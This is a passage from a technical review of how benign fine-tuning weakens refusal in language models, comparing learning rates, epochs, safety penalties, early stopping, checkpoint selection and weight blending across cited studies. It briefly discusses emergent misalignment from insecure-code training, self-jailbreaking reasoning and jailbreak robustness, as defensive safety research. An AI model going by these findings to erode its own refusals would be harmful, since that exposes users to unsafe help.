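Doubling the number of epochs did little harm with a cosine learning-rate schedule. Holding the rate at 5e-5 lowered instruction following by about 5 points compared with the 16-epoch cosine run and had smaller effects on reasoning. At a constant 1e-4, all four scores fell sharply. The competition mathematics score peaked at 56.7% after four epochs and then declined, and the model's answers became long again at some later checkpoints.

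The higher rate did more damage than the cumulative learning rate would suggest. Halfway through the run at 1e-4, the cumulative learning rate was about 0.058, close to the 0.061 of the entire constant-rate run at 5e-5. But the model scored only 49.7% on competition mathematics at that point, compared with 64.7% at the end of the 5e-5 run. Fewer passes over the data don't explain the gap, because the 5e-5 run had already reached 64.0% after eight epochs.

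The early drop and recovery also appeared at constant rates, so the cosine schedule does not cause them.

Ren and colleagues do not report ASR for any of the 16-epoch runs. Refusal might have kept declining as reasoning deteriorated, or harmful answers might have become rarer because the model was less capable.

### Runs that start from safety-trained models

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned safety-trained chat models using rank-16 LoRA on AM-DeepSeek, a set of mathematics, programming and general problems with long reasoning. The example answers for their main runs averaged about 2,400 tokens. They also tried MetaMathQA, which has step-by-step mathematics solutions without a marked reasoning section.

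The harm column gives the share of HEx-PHI prompts whose answers GPT-4o-mini scored at least 3 out of 5. Ren and colleagues used a stricter standard.

| Model | Data and number of examples | Rate, epochs | Harm | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AM-DeepSeek, 10,000 | 5e-5, 3 | 10.0% → 20.3% | 29.7% → 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AM-DeepSeek, 10,000 | 2.5e-5, 4 | 13.3% → 25.3% | 33.3% → 35.7% |
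| Qwen2.5-14B | AM-DeepSeek, 24,000 | 2e-4, 3 | 7.0% → 6.3% | 38.4% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AM-DeepSeek, 10,000 | 5e-5, 5 | 7.0% → 4.7% | 38.4% → 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MetaMathQA, 10,000 | 5e-5, 3 | 10.0% → 12.7% | 29.7% → 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | AM-DeepSeek, 24,337 | 5e-5, 3 | 12.7% → 5.0% | 28.8% → 28.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | AM-DeepSeek, 24,337 | 5e-5, 3 | 34.0% → 30.7% | 41.5% → 19.0% |

Harm roughly doubled in the first two runs but did not rise measurably in either 14B run, even though the cumulative learning rate was more than twenty times higher in one than in the other. The run at 2e-4 used a batch size of 2, which gives 36,000 steps and a cumulative rate of about 3.6 if the learning rate fell to zero. The run at 5e-5 used a batch size of 8, which gives 6,250 steps and a cumulative rate of about 0.16 on the same assumption. The comparison is imperfect because the two 14B runs also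 differed in dataset size and numerical precision.

Huang and colleagues tested 32B models that gave far more harmful answers than the original chat model, so model size alone does not explain why the 14B model kept its safety. Those models were trained with different data and methods, any of which could explain the difference.

Zhu and colleagues' runs also do not support a fixed trade-off between refusal and reasoning. The 3B and 7B models became less safe without a clear gain in reasoning, while the 14B model gained 6 to 8 points on GPQA without becoming more harmful, though its results on competition mathematics were mixed. Ministral's reasoning deteriorated badly, so its slightly lower harm score is poor evidence that it retained its refusal behavior.

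These are all before-and-after comparisons, mostly with one run per setting. Increases of 10 and 12 points are larger than the usual spread between seeds, but a change from 7.0% to 4.7% is only seven prompts. Since the learning rate, number of epochs and model often changed together, the table does not show how a higher rate or an extra epoch would affect any one model.

### Changing refusal at the same dose

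Zhu and colleagues then repeated the 3B and 7B runs with the same data, learning rates and numbers of epochs, but with a penalty in the training loss. For each chosen layer, they estimated a direction in the model's internal activations that separates refusing from complying. The penalty discourages movement along that direction:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}d_\ell^{\,2}$$

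L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, M is the set of penalised layers, d_ℓ is how far the activations in layer ℓ have moved along the direction, and γ is the penalty weight, set to 0.5.

With the penalty, the 3B model gave harmful answers to 10.0% of the prompts and the 7B model to 11.3%, about the same as before fine-tuning or slightly better. GPQA accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than in the ordinary runs. In the 3B model, penalizing seven layers failed because the activations still shifted in later layers, and safety recovered only when the penalty covered 14 layers. In the 7B model, the penalty worked partly by making long reasoning less common in responses to harmful prompts.

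Yong and Bach achieved a similar result by changing the data. They retrained s1.1-7B from its original chat model on the same 1,000 reasoning examples, plus varying numbers of examples that reason about whether a request is safe. With 50 of these, the model refused over 95% of harmful prompts and kept its accuracy on science and mathematics. At a fixed number of epochs and batch size, 50 extra examples add about 5% more steps, so the model kept its refusals despite slightly more training. The added examples include harmful requests, so the data were no longer strictly benign.

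After training on the safety examples, the model's reasoning still contained justifications for complying (self-jailbreaking) in about 37% of its safe responses, but the model refused anyway.

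## Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

Early stopping means ending training before the planned last step, or keeping an earlier checkpoint from a finished run. It needs no extra data or change to the training loss. However, it can preserve refusal without sacrificing much performance on the new task only if the model learns most of that task before it loses most of its refusals.

### The condition for early stopping

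Let g(t) be the share of the final task gain that a model has reached by step t, and r(t) the share of the final refusal loss. A good stopping point has g close to 1 and r close to 0. Suppose that both approach their final values exponentially, at speeds set by the constants a and b:

$$g(t)=1-e^{-t/a},\qquad r(t)=1-e^{-t/b}$$

The model reaches 90% of its task gain at about t = 2.3a. By then it has suffered a share of the refusal loss equal to

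$$1-0.1^{\,a/b}$$

If refusal declines ten times more slowly than the model learns the task, only 21% of the eventual refusal loss has happened when the model reaches 90% of its eventual task gain, and stopping there avoids the other 79%. If the two speeds are equal, 90% of the refusal loss has happened by that point, so stopping avoids the last 10% of the loss but also gives up the last 10% of the task gain. If refusal declines ten times faster, almost all of the loss has already happened.

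In a real run, refusal may fall and later partly recover. If it does, r is greater than 1 for a while, and an early checkpoint can be both less accurate and less safe than the final one.

### A success on insecure code

The most explicit test of early stopping used non-benign data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models and GPT-4o on 5,400 coding examples for one epoch, or about 43 steps at a batch size of 128.

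For the open models, they looked for the latest checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then. The table lists the seven runs in which misalignment eventually appeared.

| Run | Share of task learned | Last safe step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 200) | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base (seed 200) | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (seed 200) | 98.5% | 36 |
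| Qwen3-235B (seed 100) | 96.6% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 100) | 93.3% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (seed 200) | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 200) | 75.1% | 12 |

In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before misalignment became detectable, so early stopping could have kept most of the learning while avoiding detectable misalignment. But the safe stopping step varied a lot, even between two seeds of Qwen3-235B, so a developer can't copy a step number from one run to the next.

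The result provides little evidence about refusal. The test consisted of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the model would do after a betrayal, and Schreiber and Goldstein deliberately left out requests for harmful help. They also compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to remove the loss of alignment that any fine-tuning can cause, which is the effect that matters in benign fine-tuning.

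Early stopping was also less protective against adversarial prompts. The early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B responded to them much like the fully trained model, while the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted them about as well as its secure-code copy. A checkpoint that looks safe on plain prompts therefore needs a separate test with jailbreaks.

Schreiber and Goldstein could not access GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they lowered its learning rate instead. A learning-rate multiplier of 0.03 removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

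### Accuracy and safety at the same epochs

Vishnubhotla and colleagues come closest to a direct test of early stopping on benign data. They measured task accuracy and unsafe answers in safety-trained models after each of five epochs, and their results mostly count against stopping early.

ARC and BoolQ are fairly easy tasks, and accuracy on them rose quickly and then levelled off. A developer could therefore stop early without losing much accuracy, but would gain little safety, because the most accurate Llama-3.1-8B checkpoint gave unsafe answers to 6.5% of harmful prompts after ARC and 7.8% after BoolQ, compared with 5.1% before fine-tuning. The Qwen models' safety scores after training on these tasks varied widely, partly because Llama Guard misjudged one-letter answers.

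On GSM8K and Science10k, stopping after the second epoch would generally have produced a less accurate and less safe model than the final one.

Early stopping may work better at a low learning rate. In the runs by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at 5e-6, safety fell slowly at first and faster later. Stopping early would help there if the model could learn its task during the slow phase, which probably depends on how hard the task is.

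### Long reasoning

GSM8K and Science10k involve reasoning, but their example answers average only about 290 and 340 tokens. No published experiment appears to track both refusal and reasoning accuracy across successive checkpoints while a safety-trained model learns from long chains of thought. Early stopping is therefore untested in that setting, and the indirect evidence is mostly discouraging.

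In the runs by Ren and colleagues, which started from pretrained models, the first epoch produced only about a quarter of the eventual gain in programming but probably around half or more of the increase in harmful answers. Stopping after that epoch would have given up most of the improvement outside mathematics and prevented at most about half of that increase.

The finished models that Huang and colleagues compared show a slightly better trade-off. LIMO-32B had half of s1.1-32B's gain on graduate-level science questions but only 29% of its increase in harmful answers. These are separate models trained on different data, so they do not show what happens at the midpoint of one run. If a single run did follow the same pattern, stopping halfway would be a reasonable compromise.

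Results from Zhu and colleagues may explain why reasoning and refusal loss might appear together. Before fine-tuning, their 3B and 7B models never wrote a marked reasoning section. Afterwards, they wrote one for 46% and 60% of the harmful prompts, and the answers that followed such reasoning were far more often harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers with long reasoning | Harmful answers without it |
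|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 4.2% |

If long reasoning causes most of this harm, an early checkpoint would be safer mainly because it has not yet learned to reason at length, which is what the training is meant to teach. The comparison can't prove that long reasoning is the cause, because the prompts that triggered it may have been harder to refuse anyway.

However, changing the training loss can separate long reasoning from harmful answers, which early stopping might not do. When Zhu and colleagues penalised movement away from refusal, the 3B model used long reasoning on every harmful prompt, and only about 10% of its answers were harmful.

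### Forgetting that starts early

Joshi and colleagues argue that severe forgetting begins early in training, so overtraining is not the main problem and training for fewer epochs would not prevent it.

Their example is a Qwen2.5-7B model trained first on chemistry and then on tool use. With a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 32 in the second stage, it reached 64.26% on tool use but forgot much of its chemistry. When the rate was lowered to 1e-5 and the batch size to 16, with the same two epochs, it learned tool use and kept its chemistry. The early forgetting affected a recently learned skill, not refusal, although chat models also learn refusal late in training.

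This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who describe misalignment as a late product of overtraining. Part of the difference is in what counts as late. The misalignment they observed appeared within about 40 updates, but the first epoch of the tool-use stage alone took about 126 (4,046 examples at a batch size of 32), so a change after 30 updates would be late in their experiment and very early in the tool-use stage. The two experiments also differed in method, data and outcome, so neither establishes when refusal will disappear in another run.

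If most of the refusal loss occurs before the first useful checkpoint, the remedy is to lower the learning rate and retrain. A developer can find this out only by saving checkpoints during the first epoch.

### Two rules for choosing a model

Developers usually keep the model with the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues propose two rules that also consider what the model has lost. They used these rules to choose between learning rates and batch sizes, but the rules also work for choosing between checkpoints within one run.

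The first rule picks the model with the highest sum

$$U=\Delta_{\text{task}}+\Delta_{\text{ret}}$$

where Δ_task is the change in accuracy on the new task and Δ_ret is the change in retention, the average score on nine older abilities. The second rule sets a limit ε on the loss of retention and picks the model with the largest task gain within it:

$$\max\ \Delta_{\text{task}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\Delta_{\text{ret}}\le\varepsilon$$

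The table compares the rules for Qwen2.5-7B. Figures are percentage points, with the change in retention in brackets.

| New task | Best task score | Best sum | Best gain, limit of 2 points | Best gain, limit of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +36.8 (−8.5) | +34.6 (−1.4) | +34.6 | +35.6 |
| Tool use | +28.5 (−2.8) | +28.5 (−2.8) | +25.1 | +28.5 |
| Law | +23.3 (−9.9) | +23.3 (−9.9) | +7.3 | +7.3 |

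In chemistry, choosing the checkpoint by task score alone raised the gain by 2.2 points but lowered retention by 7.1 points, so their sum fell from 33.2 to 28.3. On a test set of 407 questions, 2.2 points is about nine questions, so the developer would have given up a lot of retention for a difference that another seed might erase.

On the law task, the choice of rule makes a large difference. Choosing by the sum selects a model that gained 23.3 points on the task but lost 9.9 points of retention. A limit of 2 or 3 points on the retention loss excludes that model and leaves one with less than a third of the gain. Which model is better depends on how much the lost abilities matter in the intended use, so it cannot be determined by a formula.

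Choosing a checkpoint by safety alone can be just as wasteful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA checkpoints chosen for the highest accuracy with those chosen for the fewest unsafe answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the most accurate checkpoint scored 67.8% with 3.2% unsafe answers, and the safest scored 49.7% with 2.5%. The safest checkpoint was 18 percentage points less accurate and gave about 12 fewer unsafe answers out of 1,840, a difference small enough to be partly due to chance.

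### Cheaper validation and search

Testing every candidate on nine abilities takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a set of three tests that would lead to the same choices. On the chemistry task, 23 of the 84 possible sets led to the same choice of model as all nine tests, both for ordinary fine-tuning and for self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains a model on its own answers under the guidance of a copy that can see the reference answer.

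From these 23 sets, they chose the one made up of MMLU, MATH (a mathematics test) and WildGuardTest. On tool use and law, this set again led to the same choices as all nine tests. Twelve of the 23 sets did equally well, so the result did not depend on a lucky pick. For the rest, regret, which is how far the chosen model's sum U falls short of the best available, was always below 1.4 points.

They also shortened the search over training settings, which covers 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes. The search begins with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate, 3e-5. If the model loses more than 2 points of retention, the next run uses a lower rate. Otherwise, it uses a higher one. Each run halves the remaining range, so after three runs no rates remain to test. A fourth run then tries a larger batch size at the best rate so far. If that doesn't raise the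 sum, the search ends.

This search, applied afterwards to the complete results for the 7B model, needed four of the 21 settings on each task. Its regret was zero for chemistry and tool use and 2.72 points for law. The 2-point threshold caused the regret on law, where the best sum was at 5e-5 but retention fell by 9.9 points. The search must have moved to lower rates after its first run, because moving to higher rates would have led straight to 5e-5.

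A developer could use the same search to find the highest learning rate that meets a limit on refusal loss, provided that the loss grows fairly steadily with the rate. The search is unreliable for choosing an epoch, because unsafe answers can rise and then fall within a run. The checkpoint from the fourth epoch may be acceptable even if the one from the second is not, so the developer needs to test each saved checkpoint.

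### A separate limit for refusal

An average of many abilities gives refusal too little weight. WildGuardTest makes up one ninth of the retention score that Joshi and colleagues use, so under the first rule a 1-point gain on the new task cancels a 9-point drop on WildGuardTest. With the three-test set, the same gain still cancels a 3-point drop.

Gains on other benchmarks can also hide refusal loss. In the 14B model's chemistry run, an 8.2-point rise in coding offset the 7.9-point fall on WildJailbreak, so the model would have passed a 2-point limit on average retention. It would also have passed on the three-test set, since WildGuardTest fell by only 2 points and the set leaves out WildJailbreak.

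In another example, a 7B model trained on tool use kept slightly more of its older abilities with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning (59.8 against 59.1 on average), but scored lower on WildJailbreak (15.8 against 17.6). A developer who compared only the averages would have picked the model with less resistance to jailbreaks.

The better procedure is to apply the second rule to refusal. The developer sets a minimum refusal rate on harmful prompts, a separate minimum for jailbreaks, and a maximum refusal rate on harmless prompts. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the best task accuracy among those that meet all three limits. If none does, the developer tries a lower learning rate or a different method.

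The limits have to allow for measurement error. Suppose the minimum refusal rate is 92%. With 300 prompts, the standard error at that rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a model would need to score about 94.6% for the developer to be reasonably sure that its true rate is above 92%. With 1,840 prompts, 93.0% would be enough. These figures account only for the error from the choice of prompts, and differences between seeds add more uncertainty.

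Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured refusal rate tends to overstate its true rate. If eight checkpoints had the same true refusal rate and independent errors, the highest measured rate would exceed the true rate by about 1.4 standard errors on average, or 2.2 percentage points with 300 prompts. Testing all checkpoints on the same prompts reduces this bias because they share some of the error, but it does not remove it. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test on new prompts. Joshi and colleagues split most of their tests this way, using, for example, 300 WildGuardTest prompts to choose a checkpoint and 1,425 for the final result.

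### Blending in the original weights

A developer can also finish the run and then move the model part of the way back. Interpolation takes a weighted average of the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ_FT:

$$\theta_w=w\,\theta_0+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{FT}}$$

With LoRA this needs almost no work, because multiplying the scaling factor α/r by 1 − w has the same effect.

A simple model shows why blending the original and fine-tuned weights can remove a larger share of the refusal loss than of the task gain. Suppose that task error is quadratic with its minimum at the fine-tuned weights, and that refusal loss is quadratic with its minimum at the original weights. If the original weights get weight w in the blend, it keeps 1 − w² of the task gain and (1 − w)² of the refusal loss. An equal blend keeps 75% of the gain and 25% of the loss. With w = 0.25, the shares are 94% and 56%.

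The one relevant measurement roughly fits the quadratic estimate. If Kim and colleagues blended their default Dolly model, the quadratic estimate for an equal blend is an ASR of 4%. This is closer than a proportional estimate to their apparent result of under 3%. The MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady, but it does not measure how much of the Dolly training the blend preserved.

Blending is easier to adjust than early stopping because each value of w gives another candidate model without further training. The developer can judge these candidates by the same limits as the checkpoints. Blending could also help where refusal falls in the first few steps, since it does not depend on stopping at the right step. No published study has tested it on long reasoning, and no one appears to have compared it with an early checkpoint at equal task accuracy.

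### The moving average

Kim and colleagues instead recommend taking an exponential moving average of the weights during training. On Dolly, this lowered the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 15.96% to 2.70%, compared with 4.62% for their best tuned settings. On Alpaca, it lowered the ASR from 18.46% to 3.08%. The MT-Bench score fell slightly on Dolly, from 4.46 to 4.33, and rose on Alpaca, from 4.98 to 5.38.

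On WildJailbreak, the average also reduced Llama-2's unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 57.50% to 37.25%, and the share of harmless prompts the model answered barely changed (80.48% to 80.00%). Tuning had lowered both rates. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average left more unsafe answers to jailbreaks than tuning did (70.55% against 66.70%) but preserved more harmless answers.

These are strong results, but the published formula does not explain them. After each step t, the method updates the average as

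$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

where θ_t are the weights from ordinary training and η is the weight on the old average. Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in their description of the set-up, but their headline result matches the run with 0.25 in a later comparison.

With η = 0.25, the latest weights make up 75% of the average, the previous step's weights about 19%, and those from the step before that about 5%. The original model's share after t steps is 0.25^t, which is about one in a million after ten steps. The average therefore trails ordinary training by about a third of a step and should behave almost exactly like the ordinary fine-tuned model.

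The result would differ if each new step started from the average. Let u_t be the change that the optimiser makes at step t. Then θ_t is the old average plus u_t, and the formula becomes

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)(\bar\theta_{t-1}+u_t)=\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,u_t$$

This is ordinary training with a learning rate multiplied by 1 − η. At η = 0.25, the rate falls from 2e-5 to 1.5e-5. This might help a little, but Kim and colleagues tested rates as low as 1e-5, and their best settings still gave an ASR of 4.62%.

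The main text describes the version without feedback, in which training optimises the ordinary weights and updates the average alongside them. The appendix doesn't mention a feedback step or include code. Further runs on Dolly give some clues about what the software did.

| η | Steps between updates of the average | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| no average | – | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.19% | 4.00 |
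| 0.25 | 1 | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0% | 3.29 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 12.12% | 3.56 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 12.69% | 3.51 |

These results fit neither version. Without feedback, all the averages would be nearly identical to the ordinary model. With feedback, updating every step and updating every ten steps would both lower the effective learning rate by a quarter, yet the ASR differs by 10 points between those two runs.

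One possible explanation is that the software kept pulling the model towards its original weights instead of towards a running average. If it did so every K steps, and each step moved the weights by u in the same direction, the distance from the original model would settle at

$$d=\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\,K\,u$$

right after each pull. For η = 0.25 and a pull at every step, this is three steps' worth of movement. It is 1.5 steps for η = 0.4, 15 and 30 steps for the two less frequent updates, and 99 steps for η = 0.01. The ASR rises with this distance in every case except the last. That is a good match for five runs, but it remains a guess about the implementation. The MT-Bench scores fit less well, since a model so close to its starting point should score about as well as the original.

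A model that never gets more than three updates away from its original weights would keep its refusals for much the same reason as a model that stopped training after three steps, and it would probably have learned about as little. A developer who tries the moving average should therefore test accuracy on the new task, which MT-Bench does not measure, and check how far the final weights have moved from the original ones.
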